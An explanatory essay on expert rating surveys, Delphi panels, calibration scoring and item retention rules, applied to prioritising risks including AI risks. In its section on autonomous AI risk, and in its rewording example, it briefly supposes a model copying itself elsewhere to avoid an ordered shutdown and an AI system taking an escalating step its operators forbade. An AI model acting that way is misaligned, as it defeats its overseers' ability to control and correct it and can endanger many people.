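# Expert rating surveys for prioritising future risks, including risks from AI

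## What an expert rating panel is and what its scales record

An expert rating panel is a group of selected specialists who rate the same list of items, which may be statements, scenarios or risks, usually by choosing one of a few ordered answers. Governments, research institutes and companies convene these panels to plan for events that have rarely or never happened, such as the use of a new kind of weapon. They often turn the ratings into a ranked list of priorities.

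A panellist who ticks "agree" for the item "AI will make a nuclear crisis harder to control" may think AI is very likely to play some part in the next crisis, or that its part, likely or not, would be a large one. Some people agree because they feel sure of a modest effect, and others because the subject worries them and they want somebody to work on it. Disagreement is also ambiguous, since it could come from someone who expects armed forces to keep AI out of nuclear command, or from someone who expects AI to help officials calm a crisis. The item is only about what AI would do in a crisis, so even a unanimous panel would leave open how likely a nuclear crisis is.

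### Ordered answers and numbers

Agree-disagree scales were developed to measure attitudes, not to make forecasts. In 1932 the American psychologist Rensis Likert published a technique for measuring attitudes to subjects such as race relations and international affairs. Respondents read a series of statements on one subject and chose one of five ordered answers to each, from strong approval to strong disapproval. Likert coded the answers 1 to 5 and added them up to get each respondent's score. The score didn't depend much on any single statement, since the oddities of one wording could cancel out those of another.

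A rating panel's conveners reverse this procedure by combining many people's answers to one statement into a score for that statement. Combining the answers doesn't cancel out any ambiguity in the wording, because every panellist read the same words. Researchers call the answer format a Likert-type scale, and it usually has five, seven or nine steps.

The arithmetic that can be done with Likert-type answers depends on the type of scale. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, sorted scales by the operations used to produce their numbers. An ordinal scale, such as mineral hardness, needs only a way to tell more from less. An interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, also needs a way to show that two steps are equal. A ratio scale, such as length or a simple count, has a true zero as well. Likert-type answers are ordinal. "Strongly agree" means more agreement than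 "agree", but nobody has shown that the step between them is as large as the step from "neutral" to "agree", or that two panellists have the same steps in mind.

Stevens considered a statistic suitable for a scale if its result holds under every change of numbers the scale allows, and an ordinal scale allows any recoding that keeps the order. The median (the middle answer when the ratings are in order) meets this test, but the mean does not. Suppose five panellists all give item A a 4, while item B gets 5, 5, 5, 3 and 1. The means are 4.0 and 3.8, so A ranks first. If the top answer is coded as 8 instead of 5, on the view that "strongly agree" is a much bigger commitment than "agree", A's mean stays at 4.0 but B's rises to 5.6. B now ranks first, although no panellist has changed an answer. B has the higher median under either coding.

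Averages can still be useful despite this problem. Stevens conceded that treating ordinal scores as numbers often leads to fruitful results, and described the resulting means as wrong to the extent that the steps are unequal. Some comparisons also hold under any numbering that keeps the steps in order. If, at every step, at least as large a share of the panel rates A at or above that step as rates B there, B's mean cannot be higher than A's. When A has the larger share at some steps and B at others, as in the example, renumbering the steps can reverse the order of the means. If the published means of two such items differ by a tenth of a point, which one is higher may depend only on the choice of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 as codes. The number of steps on the scale can also affect the outcome.

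### Rating in rounds

Many panels rate their items more than once. In a Delphi study, panellists answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and may then revise their own. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the method in the late 1940s and early 1950s for military forecasting. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey asked seven experts, four of them economists, how many Hiroshima-type atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need against the United States. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and after further questionnaires the range narrowed to between 167 and 360. The report stayed top secret for ten years. Dalkey and Helmer (1963) then described the method's aim in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* as obtaining the most reliable consensus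 of opinion from a group of experts.

That first question asked for a count, on a scale with a true zero. Ordered rating scales are a later habit in Delphi work, and the procedure is much the same with either. Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues (2023), in *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels*, describe the classical sequence:

1. In an open round, which some studies skip, panellists name the issues they think worth rating, and the conveners turn these into closed questions.
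2. Each panellist answers the questions alone and explains the answers.
3. The conveners collate the answers, take the names off and send back a summary. It typically gives a median or mean, a measure of spread and an overview of the explanations, alongside the panellist's own earlier answers.
4. Panellists confirm or revise their answers, and the conveners may repeat the cycle.
5. The study stops when answers have become stable, when the panel reaches consensus, or when the conveners have run a set number of rounds.

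Panel procedures vary. Helmer-Hirschberg (1967), in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, described a version with four questionnaires, in which panellists whose answers fell outside the middle half of the group's were invited to defend or reconsider them. Khodyakov and colleagues report that two or three rounds are generally enough. Panellists drop out in further rounds, and some who stay may move towards the majority just to finish.

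Anonymity in a Delphi study is meant to weaken the influence of admired or domineering colleagues, and it lets panellists change their minds without losing face. It cannot make the later answers independent. A single survey collects separate opinions once, whereas the final ratings of a Delphi study are partly a reaction to the group's earlier ratings, so agreement among thirty panellists in the third round does not amount to thirty independent judgements. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, reported that opinions converged markedly in most cases, mainly between the first round and the second, when panellists first see how the others answered. Either good arguments or deference to the group's middle answer could produce that pattern. Panellists' written explanations may help distinguish the two, but convergence alone cannot, and it does not show that the group has become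 more accurate.

Some versions, such as the policy Delphi, do not aim at convergence. The conveners of a policy Delphi pick panellists with opposed views, sometimes as many as fifty, and try to find out which options each side could accept. In the version most common in medicine, the panellists are not anonymous to each other. Nine to eighteen experts rate privately, meet to discuss the items they disagreed on, and rate again.

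### Four questions that look alike

The result depends on what the conveners asked, whether the panel rates once or in rounds. Four kinds of question are common, and the nuclear item can illustrate each.

| Question | Possible wording | What a high answer means |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | How far do you agree that AI will make a nuclear crisis harder to control? | The rater accepts the statement, for reasons the scale does not separate |
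| Importance | How important is this problem for defence policy? | The rater thinks it deserves attention, by the rater's own criteria |
| Severity | If AI did make a nuclear crisis harder to control, how great would the harm be? | The harm would be large, supposing that the event happens |
| Probability | What is the chance that, by the end of 2035, a false warning from an AI system leads a nuclear-armed state to raise its alert level? | The rater expects a defined event by a fixed date |

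Only answers to the probability question can later be contradicted by events, and only if the event leaves public evidence. Khodyakov and colleagues associate this question with forecasting studies, while health researchers commonly rate treatments on several criteria using scales of five to nine points. Policy Delphi panels rate importance, desirability and feasibility, and often the rater's confidence as well. Confidence needs a separate question because it can apply to any answer, and a panellist may be very confident that an event is unlikely.

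Conveners can also combine two of these questions. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a Delphi study of 24 AI risks in which each expert spread 100 points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the following five years. The points on each level give the expert's probability for that level. On an ordinary five-point severity scale, the expert would have had to pick a single level, with no way to show uncertainty. The same panel used ordinary five-point scales to rate how vulnerable various groups were to each risk and how responsible they were for dealing with it.

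The experts also named the three risks that concerned them most. The resulting ranking can differ widely from the severity ranking. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it came 8th for concern but 20th for severity. The difference in questions does not explain all of the gap, because experts rated severity only for risks within their own expertise but could choose from all 24 when naming concerns. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside a person's field may be more salient, or that people worry about things the severity levels do not fully capture.

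### Why agreement does not measure risk

Risk managers usually treat a risk as a likelihood combined with a harm. Under the international standard ISO 31000, as Saeri and colleagues summarise it, organisations should rank risks by impact weighted by likelihood. For a single outcome with probability *p* and harm *h*, the expected harm is *p* × *h*. If an event has several possible outcomes, its expected harm is the sum of *p* × *h* over all of them.

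Suppose a panel believes that event A has a 2 per cent chance of killing a million people, and that event B has a 90 per cent chance of killing a thousand. The expected deaths are 20,000 for A and 900 for B. If the conveners ask the panellists how far they agree that each event "will happen", they will disagree for A and agree for B, so B will rank first. The panellists have answered the question correctly, but the conveners didn't ask for the probability *p* or the harm *h*, and no later analysis can recover them from a tick beside "agree".

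Asking experts to rate both likelihood and severity on ordered scales is an improvement, but the two ratings still can't be meaningfully multiplied. Multiplying a likelihood of 4 by a severity of 5 gives 20, but the 4 and 5 are only codes for ordered categories. Multiplication requires numbers with known distances between them and a true zero, such as percentages and numbers of deaths.

### Consensus and priority

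Consensus means that raters give similar answers, which is different from priority, meaning that one item matters more than another. A panel can have either without the other. Saeri and colleagues counted a vulnerability or responsibility rating as a consensus when at least 90 per cent of answers lay within one point of the median and more than 60 per cent lay exactly on it. By that rule, the experts agreed for most of the risks that the companies supplying computing power and data are only minimally vulnerable. This clear consensus is not a reason to prioritise protecting those companies.

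The reverse case, priority without consensus, is at least as important for rare disasters. If half a panel gives an event a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe and the other half gives it almost none, the event may well deserve more attention than any item on which everybody agrees. Priority can also depend on things outside the ratings, such as whether anyone knows how to reduce the risk, which Saeri and colleagues did not ask their panel.

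Part of the confusion comes from how researchers use the word "consensus". Khodyakov and colleagues give the example of a rule that requires 75 per cent of answers to be above 7 on a nine-point scale. An item that every panellist rated 2 would fail. Such a rule requires ratings to be both high and similar, so a reader who sees that an item "did not reach consensus" cannot tell whether the panel was divided or agreed that the item deserved a low rating.

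### AI that people use and AI that acts on its own

Survey items about AI can also be divided into non-autonomous and autonomous risks. A non-autonomous AI risk is harm that arises from people using AI, deploying it, racing to build it or relying on it, without the system pursuing aims of its own. For example, a criminal group might have a model write malware. An autonomous AI risk is harm that arises because a system acts on its own against what its developers or users intended, as when a model managing a company's servers copies itself elsewhere to avoid a shutdown its operators ordered.

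Many cases combine danger from people with danger from AI systems. The list of risks that Saeri and colleagues used has one entry for weapons and cyberattacks, which covers people deliberately using AI as a tool, and another for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or at designing weapons. These capabilities may cause harm through misuse, through an accident, or through a system whose goals conflict with human ones. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the entries overlap, and that an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both. Experts who rate dangerous capabilities highly could therefore be worried about people, AI systems or both.

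The nuclear item has the same problem. Officers could lose control of a crisis because they trust a mistaken warning from a system that is working as designed, or because a system takes an escalating step that its operators had forbidden. The first failure calls for changes in training and procedure and the second for technical work on the system, but a panellist who expects only the first ticks the same box as one who expects only the second.

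## Three views of what the ratings are good for

Specialists disagree about how much weight such ratings deserve. Defenders of expert panels consider the ratings the best guide available when data are missing and a decision cannot wait. Critics say the ratings record a group's opinions, which may be worth having, but do not measure risk. Advocates of scoring would replace the ratings with experts' probabilities for defined outcomes, which can be compared with what happens to find out which experts to trust.

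### Structured judgement where data are missing

Olaf Helmer (1967; listed as Helmer-Hirschberg in RAND's catalogue) made the case for panels in *Analysis of the Future*. He argued that planners without an adequate theory can either wait until political and economic questions become as tractable as questions in physics, or gather experts' intuitions and use them as systematically as possible. A mathematical model doesn't remove the need for intuition, because somebody still has to judge what to put into it, where it applies and what its output means.

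Helmer-Hirschberg and Rescher (1960) had already laid the philosophical groundwork in *On the Epistemology of the Inexact Sciences*. They argued that explanation and prediction have the same logical structure in the exact sciences, where the laws that explain last year's eclipse also predict the next one. In engineering, medicine and most of the social sciences, they argued, the two differ in structure, so these fields may need tools made specially for prediction. The paper proposed the systematic use of expert judgement as one such tool, along with simulation and gaming.

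In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) sorted the material behind decisions by how much evidence supports it. He called well-confirmed statements knowledge, statements with almost no support speculation, and the broad area between them opinion. Much policy depends on opinion. In his account, analysts usually leave it to a final step called interpretation, in which a decision-maker applies "judgment" or "wisdom" and nobody examines how. If he is right, the usual alternative to a panel is one official's unexamined opinion, and a panel only has to improve on that to be useful.

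Dalkey also gave a mathematical reason for pooling numerical estimates. The panel's median is at least as close to the true value as half the panellists' answers are, however those answers are spread. If the true value lies above the median, every panellist at or below the median is at least as far from the truth as the median is, and those panellists make up at least half the group. The same reasoning applies in reverse if the true value lies below. This is a weak guarantee, and Dalkey warned that a group pools its misinformation along with its information. The guarantee also applies only to quantities that have a true value, so it does not cover questions where panellists tick "agree".

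Dalkey listed three faults of committees, and each main feature of a Delphi study addresses one of them. The most talkative members often know no more than the others, so answers are anonymous. Much of the talk serves personal or departmental interests, so only a controlled summary circulates between rounds. Members also feel pressure to conform, so the conveners calculate the group's answer, usually as a median, without requiring anyone to agree to it. Every final answer counts, and the answers may still differ widely at the end.

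In one of Helmer's examples, he and Theodore Gordon asked a panel when a machine would be able to take standard IQ tests and score above 150. The first answers ran as late as 2100. After four rounds, in which panellists with outlying answers had to defend them, the median was 1990 and the middle half of the answers fell between 1985 and 2000. According to Helmer, people without strong convictions moved towards the median, while people who thought they had a good argument tended to keep their answers. He presumed that convincing arguments had produced the shift.

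The RAND papers left much of the procedure open. Rowe and Wright, in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, reviewed the experiments that followed and drew eleven principles from them:

1. Choose experts who know the subject. People with no basis for their first answer may just drift towards the average of other people's guesses.
2. Choose them from different specialities, so that together they cover the whole problem.
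3. Use between five and 20 of them. Past a certain size, extra members add cost and little accuracy.
4. Feed back the average together with reasons from every panellist, including those near the middle, because people can reach the same number by different routes.
5. Continue until answers are stable, which usually takes three structured rounds. If panellists have good grounds for differing, more rounds won't help.
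6. Give every expert's final estimate equal weight.
7. Define terms clearly and briefly, and avoid emotive words. In a 1940 survey, 96 per cent of people said they believed in freedom of speech, but only 22 per cent did when the question mentioned allowing "radicals" to hold meetings.
8. Frame questions evenly. If an option would save 60 per cent of people and lose 40 per cent, give both figures.
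9. Leave out irrelevant details, which respondents tend to treat as relevant because they are there.
10. Where possible, ask for frequencies instead of probabilities or odds. In one study, 80 per cent of entrepreneurs put their own chance of success at 70 per cent or better, while as few as a third of new businesses survive. Asking how many such businesses survive draws attention to the record.
11. Check probabilities for coherence. The chances that an event will and will not happen should add up to one.

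Rowe and Wright call these principles tentative because few experiments had varied one feature of a panel at a time. Most of the principles also assume that panellists are estimating a quantity or a probability. The conveners of an agree-disagree panel can define their terms and circulate reasons, but they cannot check whether a panellist's agreement with one item is consistent with disagreement on another.

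### Ratings as a record of opinion

Sackman (1974), writing at RAND, attacked the method at length in *Delphi Assessment*. After examining about 150 Delphi studies and related works for the US Air Force, he concluded that the questionnaires collect attitudes towards the future, and that readers mistake these attitudes for forecasts.

Part of Sackman's case concerned wording. A typical item describes a complicated event in one sentence, and each panellist has to imagine the rest. His example was the question of when "mass information utilities" will become commonplace. A panellist could answer the sixteenth century if thinking of printed books, the early 1920s if thinking of radio, or a date after 2000 if thinking of interactive computing in homes across the industrialised world. He compared such items to inkblots, in which people see whatever they bring with them. If panellists have different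 events in mind, no outcome can prove the panel wrong. Some conveners went back to experts years later to ask whether the forecasts had come true, but in Sackman's view this only checked opinion against more opinion. Panellists also answer quickly. Sackman timed himself on a 207-item questionnaire and finished in 65 minutes, or about 19 seconds an item.

Sackman then judged the questionnaires by the American Psychological Association's 1966 standards for psychological tests. These standards require publishers to show that a test is valid, meaning that its scores track what they are supposed to measure, and reliable, meaning that a repeat would give similar scores. Delphi conveners seldom tried to show either. They rarely gave margins of error, and Sackman found no case in which anyone had repeated a study later with a fresh panel. One defender of the method had called it consistent because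 two panels had forecast the same 55 items separately, and the differences between their medians had a standard deviation of 3.54 years. Sackman replied that each forecast was then uncertain by seven years either way, for events that the panels expected within about 20 years. His figure looks too high, because the difference between two panels contains the errors of both. If the panels erred independently, the uncertainty would be nearer five years either way, which is still a ten-year band.

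Sackman also asked what made the panellists experts. Conveners tended to recruit people they knew and published little about the panellists' qualifications. He cited a magazine report on a panel that the consultancy Arthur D. Little had assembled to help the US government set a limit on asbestos dust. According to the report, all but one of the panel's health experts had been paid consultants to the asbestos industry or had received research support from it. Sackman thought even a well-chosen panel might add little, because laypeople often gave much the same answers. Michael Bedford of Bell Canada had found few differences between 26 experts and 25 housewives on the future of communications in the home. Sackman's own students put the events in a RAND forecast in roughly the same order as the original panel, with a correlation of about 0.7, though this was a classroom exercise about six years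 after the panel had met. Similar answers mean that conveners should have to show what the expertise added, but they don't show that expertise is worthless, since both groups could be right.

Sackman's last main charge was that the Delphi procedure manufactures consensus. In the 1930s the psychologist Muzafer Sherif placed people in a dark room with a single fixed point of light, which appears to drift because the eye has nothing to compare it with. People judging alone gave scattered estimates of how far it moved. After hearing each other's estimates for a few rounds, they settled on a common figure, even though the light had not moved. Sackman thought that Delphi panels converge for the same reason. The median looks like the correct answer, and agreeing with it saves work, because in many studies only panellists whose answers fall outside the middle half must justify them. If he was right,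 the shift that Helmer attributed to convincing arguments could have come from suggestion and convenience.

Sackman recommended that governments and companies drop conventional Delphi until experiments had established its worth, except perhaps as an informal way to explore a problem. He conceded that he had not surveyed all of Delphi's applications or proved that most of the results were wrong. He also did not compare Delphi systematically with other forecasting methods. He offered planners facing urgent decisions little to use instead, apart from the advice to hire social scientists trained in measurement.

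He did think opinions about the future were worth collecting, as long as researchers sampled them from all parts of society and reported them as attitudes. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London take a related position on AI in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). They object to surveys that treat people who work on AI as forecasters. Their main example is a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, whose organisers asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

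Part of the objection is that asking AI researchers for a forecast presumes they can predict the future better than other people, whereas sociologists of technology have argued that the people closest to a technology are often less certain about it than people one step removed. The other part is that whoever writes the outcome to be forecast decides which danger counts. A respondent who mainly fears the power of a few companies, or careless use by hospitals, can't say so, and the published figure then makes a field with many different concerns look as if it had only one. O'Donovan and colleagues instead asked more than 4,000 AI researchers to write down the one thing about AI that most worried them, and sorted the replies by hand into about 50 categories. They don't object to agree-disagree statements, which they used for other questions in the same survey. They read the answers as evidence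 of what researchers care about and don't claim to measure the dangers.

### Probabilities with a score attached

Advocates of scoring accept much of Sackman's complaint but propose a different remedy. They argue that if nobody knows whether a panel's answers are accurate, conveners should ask only for probabilities or ranges that people can later check against a public record.

The obvious difficulty is that the events of most interest are rare or distant, so the score would arrive too late to help. The mathematician Roger Cooke, working at Delft in the 1980s, dealt with this by scoring experts on other questions from the same field. His method, which he called the classical model, has since been used by volcanologists, nuclear safety analysts and the World Health Organization, among others. It has five steps:

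1. The analyst writes calibration questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn but the experts do not. For a panel on AI-assisted crime, one might be how many voice-cloning frauds a certain police force recorded last quarter.
2. For each question, every expert gives three numbers: a low value that the truth has a 5 per cent chance of falling below, a median, and a high value that it has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding. These divide the possible answers into four intervals, with probabilities of 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent.
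3. The analyst counts how many true answers fell into each interval and works out how likely so poor a match, or a worse one, would be if the expert's probabilities were right. This is the accuracy score. It runs from 0 to 1, and a low score means that bad luck is an unlikely excuse.
4. The analyst measures how informative the expert was. Narrow ranges score higher than wide ones.
5. The analyst multiplies the two scores, gives no weight to experts whose accuracy is below a cut-off, and scales the remaining products so that they add up to one. These are the experts' weights on the questions that nobody can yet answer.

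For step 3, let *N* be the number of calibration questions, *s* the share of true answers that fell into an interval, and *p* the probability the expert gave that interval. The mismatch is 2*N* times the sum of *s* × ln(*s*/*p*) over the four intervals. If the expert's probabilities are right, the mismatch approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, which the analyst uses to calculate the score.

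Suppose three experts each answer ten calibration questions. The counts and informativeness scores below are invented, but the accuracy scores are calculated with the formula. The cut-off is 0.05.

| Expert | True answers in the four intervals | Accuracy | Informativeness | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.8 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| B | 1, 4, 3, 2 | 0.31 | 1.4 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
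| C | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.5 | 0.005 | 0 |

Expert C sounds the most precise, but six of the ten true answers fell outside C's ranges, when only about one should have. Suppose the panel then considers losses from AI-assisted fraud in 2035, and A, B and C put the chance of losses above some ruinous level at 10, 20 and 70 per cent. Equal weights give a group estimate of 33 per cent. Cooke's weights give 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20, or 14 per cent, because C's weight is zero.

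The scoring also discourages strategic answers. An expert who gives very wide ranges to be safe scores lower on informativeness, and one who gives narrow ranges to look impressive scores lower on accuracy. With a suitable cut-off, experts get the best long-run expected score only by stating their honest beliefs. Analysts who use the model interview experts for hours. They publish the experts' names and reasoning, but not who gave which numbers, and unlike Delphi conveners, they do not show panellists each other's answers.

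### How each side answers the others

*Delphi* (Dalkey, 1967), which predates Sackman's critique, reported an experiment relevant to his charge of conformity. In it, 23 people answered 20 questions of fact, saw a summary of the group's answers, and answered again. A control group of 11 answered the same questions twice, with no feedback or reminder of their first answers. On all but two questions, the control group's answers converged about as much as those of the group given feedback. Pressure from a visible median cannot explain the control group's convergence, and Dalkey thought that people had reconsidered their answers. He also found signs that feedback influenced people. With feedback, the middle half of the second answers lay inside the middle half of the first answers on every question, but in the control group this happened on only 13 of the 20. The groups were small and the questions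 dull, so the result weakens Sackman's explanation but does not rule it out.

Dalkey tested reliability by pairing randomly selected groups of students, and found that the paired groups' medians agreed more closely as the groups grew. The result depended on random selection, and he admitted that nobody picks small advisory groups that way.

Rowe and Wright's broader answer to the critics is that researchers had mostly tested poor versions of Delphi. These versions used students instead of experts and general-knowledge questions instead of real problems, and they gave participants averages without reasons. The objection is fair, but it also applies to many of the experiments that Rowe and Wright count in Delphi's favour, and to real panels that circulate only medians and quartiles.

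Defenders of panels object to Cooke's approach mainly on practical grounds. Helmer wrote that if it were easy to measure experts' trustworthiness objectively, the most trustworthy should get the greatest weight, or even all of it. Rowe and Wright recommend equal weights because they doubt that conveners can usually measure trustworthiness. Good records exist mainly for repetitive tasks such as weather forecasting, and past success may have been luck. Where records are plentiful, a statistical model may do better than any expert. Cooke's supporters reply that calibration questions create a record where none existed. They add that simpler ways of judging experts work poorly. Experts' self-confidence is an unreliable guide to their skill, and in the few studies where experts ranked one another, those ranked higher tended to perform worse when measured.

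The calibration questions are the part of Cooke's method most open to criticism. Sackman objected that skill with almanac facts is little evidence of skill with complex events decades away. Cooke would agree about almanac facts, since in an early study experienced and inexperienced experts did equally well on general questions and differed only on those from their own field. But an expert who can estimate last quarter's fraud reports may still have no special insight into fraud in 2035, and it's hard to think of any question with a known answer that would test someone's judgement about human extinction.

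O'Donovan and colleagues would add that scoring worsens the framing problem, because only checkable outcomes can get onto the list. There are two good replies. First, a set of individual probabilities does show diversity, as long as the organisers publish the whole spread and not just the middle. Second, asking for a single worry also hides information. A researcher who names unemployment may also put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent, so the finding that 3 per cent named existential risk as their main worry does not show how likely the other 97 per cent think it is. Defenders of Delphi can point to the open first round, which would answer much of the complaint about framing, although Rowe and Wright found that experimenters always left it out.

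### Where the views part

Four disagreements remain after these replies. Evidence can narrow the first three, but the fourth is partly a dispute about values.

1. *Who sets the items.* Defenders of panels rely on careful conveners, or on panellists who propose items in an open round. O'Donovan and colleagues think that the choice of outcomes settles much of the result before anybody answers. Advocates of scoring are at least as open to this charge, since their method favours dangers that leave records.

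2. *Whether the scale shapes the order.* If the same beliefs yield the same ranking under different scales, averages and consensus rules, defenders can treat the ranking as the panel's own. If the order changes with the format, some of it comes from the conveners' arithmetic. Advocates of scoring regard this as a reason to ask for probabilities, which keep their meaning whichever formula comes next.

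3. *Whether the ratings come true.* For Cooke's supporters this is the main test. Defenders need only show that panels do better than the committee or lone adviser who would otherwise decide. Sackman thought most items too vague to test at all, and people who treat ratings as attitudes do not expect them to come true.

4. *Whether AI risks can be compared at all.* A government with one budget has to compare them somehow, and defenders would rather it did so with a panel than without one. O'Donovan and colleagues define risks as possible threats to things that people value, including livelihoods and democratic institutions as well as health. On that definition, anyone who ranks lost jobs against rigged elections is partly ranking values, and expertise in AI gives nobody special authority to do that. Probabilities don't remove the difficulty. Experts could agree exactly on the chance of each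 outcome and still disagree about which would be worse.

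## How items are chosen, reworded and removed

The steps for choosing items are similar in most fields. Somebody collects candidate items, reviewers check them, panellists rate them, and a rule determines which ones stay. Health researchers often publish every step, including the items they removed, so the process is easiest to follow in their studies.

### From a long list to a questionnaire

*A Standardised Core Outcome Set for Measurement and Reporting Sedentary Behaviour* (Curran, Dowd and colleagues, 2022) describes a five-stage process for developing a minimum list of things to measure in trials of ways to get adults to sit less.

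| Stage | Who decided | Items left |
|---|---|---|
| Search of 22 published trials | Research team | 110 |
| Review | Five experts and the team | 94 |
| First rating | 50 panellists | 77 (25 accepted, 52 to rate again) |
| Second rating | 41 of the same panellists | 54 |
| Ratification | The five experts | 53 |

The study was based on fifty people's ratings, but the team and five expert reviewers controlled how the list of items began and ended. During the review, the experts proposed eight new items, and the team merged others or cut them as too specialised. Panellists suggested 14 more in the first round, and the team adopted three of them in modified form. The panel endorsed the inclinometer, a sensor that detects posture from tilt, but the experts removed it at the end because few devices on the market are solely inclinometers.

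An open first round gives panellists more say over the items. In *Assessing Intellectual Disability in Culturally and Linguistically Diverse Adults*, McCabe, O'Donald and colleagues (2026) asked 20 British psychologists to describe the problems they met in such assessments. The researchers marked 268 passages in the answers, sorted them into themes and wrote 32 statements for the panel to rate. This only partly answers O'Donovan and colleagues' complaint about framing, because the researchers still chose the wording for the subjects the panellists raised.

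Conveners can also start from the literature and ask the panel what is missing. O'Driscoll, O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical Simulation in the Regulation of Software as a Medical Device*, found 19 criteria in published work for judging simulations that test medical software. They asked 39 experts to mark each one as relevant, irrelevant or "not sure", and to name any that were missing. More than half the experts rated each criterion relevant, so all 19 stayed, but the experts' comments led the team to reword most of them and lengthen the list to 55.

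### Review for relevance and clarity

Reviewers check whether an item belongs on the list and whether different people will understand it in the same way. For a panel on military AI, the item "AI will make a nuclear crisis harder to control" is clearly relevant, but a careful reviewer would object to the wording. It has no date, and it covers two different failures. The conveners could replace it with two items:

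- By the end of 2035, a nuclear-armed state raises its alert level because officers trust a mistaken warning from an AI system.
- By the end of 2035, an AI system in a nuclear-armed state takes an escalating step that its operators had forbidden.

The new items are clearer, but splitting an item can change its place in the ranking. An item that covers either of two events is at least as likely as each event alone, so each half may rank lower than the whole did. Similarly, the broader item "criminals use AI" will tend to outrank "criminals use cloned voices to defraud banks", however worried the panel is about voice cloning. Items need to be roughly similar in breadth for the ranking to be fair, and conveners have no formula for achieving this.

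Unclear wording is easier to catch, because conveners can test the questionnaire on a few people first. In *Expert Consensus on the Nutrition Care Process in Guatemalan Hospitals*, Girón, Chinchilla and colleagues (2025) had three of their 16 panellists test the first questionnaire, and made small changes as a result. Testing doesn't catch everything. Even after all the rewording by O'Driscoll and colleagues, some panellists complained in the first round that unclear wording might have affected their answers.

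For relevance, some conveners calculate a score called the content validity ratio. The American psychologist C. H. Lawshe published it in 1975 for use with employment tests. Each reviewer marks an item as essential, useful but not essential, or unnecessary. If *n* of *N* reviewers call the item essential, the ratio is:

(*n* − *N*/2) / (*N*/2)

The ratio is 1 if every reviewer calls the item essential, 0 if exactly half do and −1 if nobody does. If seven of ten reviewers call it essential, the ratio is (7 − 5) / 5, or 0.4. Lawshe's cut-off for ten reviewers is 0.62, so the item fails. Eight votes would give 0.6, which is also too low, so the item needs nine.

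The cut-off looks severe because it is meant to screen out agreement that arises by chance. If ten reviewers decided by tossing coins, eight or more would call an item essential about 5.5 per cent of the time, and nine or more about 1 per cent of the time. Lawshe wanted the probability of such a chance result to be no more than about 5 per cent. High support is less likely to arise by chance in a larger group, so for 40 reviewers the cut-off falls to 0.29, and 26 votes are enough. An item can therefore pass with 65 per cent support from 40 reviewers but fail with 70 per cent support from ten. Passing means that the support is probably real, but not necessarily strong.

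Lawshe's question, whether a skill is essential to a job, also needs care when the items are risks. A reviewer may judge that a remote catastrophe is not "essential" to a list of risks because it seems unlikely. The conveners would then remove it before the panel had rated its probability. It is safer to ask reviewers only whether an item falls within the subject and whether they understand it.

### Three rules applied to the same ratings

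Suppose an item passes review and ten panellists rate it 5, 5, 5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1. Seven chose one of the top two ratings, and two chose one of the bottom two. What happens next depends on the retention rule, and the health studies described above used three different ones.

| Retention rule | What the ten ratings show | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the item if at least 70% choose 4 or 5 | 70% did | Kept |
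| Remove the item if more than 10% choose 1 or 2, or if fewer than 60% choose 4 or 5 | 20% chose 1 or 2 | Removed |
| Keep the item if at least 85% choose 4 or 5, and rate it again if 70% to 85% do | 70% did | Rated again |

The 70 per cent rule comes from Girón and colleagues, whose panel rated statements about detecting and treating malnutrition in hospital patients. The item passes, but it would have failed if one person had chosen 3 instead of 4.

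In their first round, O'Driscoll and colleagues removed every item that more than 10 per cent of panellists had rated 1 or 2. With 35 panellists, four low ratings were enough to remove an item, even if the other 31 supported it. The rule removed 11 of the 55 items, including five that more than 60 per cent of the panel had rated as important or very important.

McCabe and colleagues used the 85 per cent rule but sent seven of their 32 statements, which were borderline, to another round, where three passed. Another six statements reached only about 68 per cent, which corresponds to 13 of 19 raters, so one more vote would have sent any of them to the next round.

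A statement that fails in one round can pass in a later one because panellists find an argument convincing, because the statement has been improved, or because different people are answering. Girón and colleagues had their panel rate three failed statements again, and all three passed. Their procedure allowed them to reword a failed statement after discussion with the panel. The respondents also changed, with 11 of the original 16 panellists answering in the second round and 12 in the third, including one who had missed the second.

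Curran and colleagues kept an item if at least half the panel rated it 7 to 9 on a nine-point scale and no more than 15 per cent rated it 1 to 3. They dropped it if the proportions were reversed. An item that 50 per cent rated highly and 40 per cent rated poorly would meet neither rule. The team reported dropping 17 items because they had not met the rule for keeping, so an item that split the panel could be dropped in the same way as one that nobody wanted.

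### When disagreement is a reason to keep an item

There is a good case for removing disputed items from a clinical guideline. Hospital staff are meant to follow the guideline, and they are unlikely to follow a recommendation consistently if a fifth of specialists reject it. Leaving it out usually does little harm, since doctors can still use their own judgement. The list by Curran and colleagues is likewise a minimum, and researchers can still measure other things.

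Survey teams also remove items because long questionnaires tire panellists, and some leave before the last round. Curran and colleagues recognised that shortening the list could lose important items, so they set a lower bar for staying in the survey (50 per cent high ratings) than for a place on the final list (70 per cent).

If a risk is left off a list, officials may assume that nobody needs to plan for it. Experts disagree most where evidence is thin, and evidence is thinnest for events that have never happened. A rule that removes items experts disagree on will therefore tend to remove unprecedented risks and keep familiar ones.

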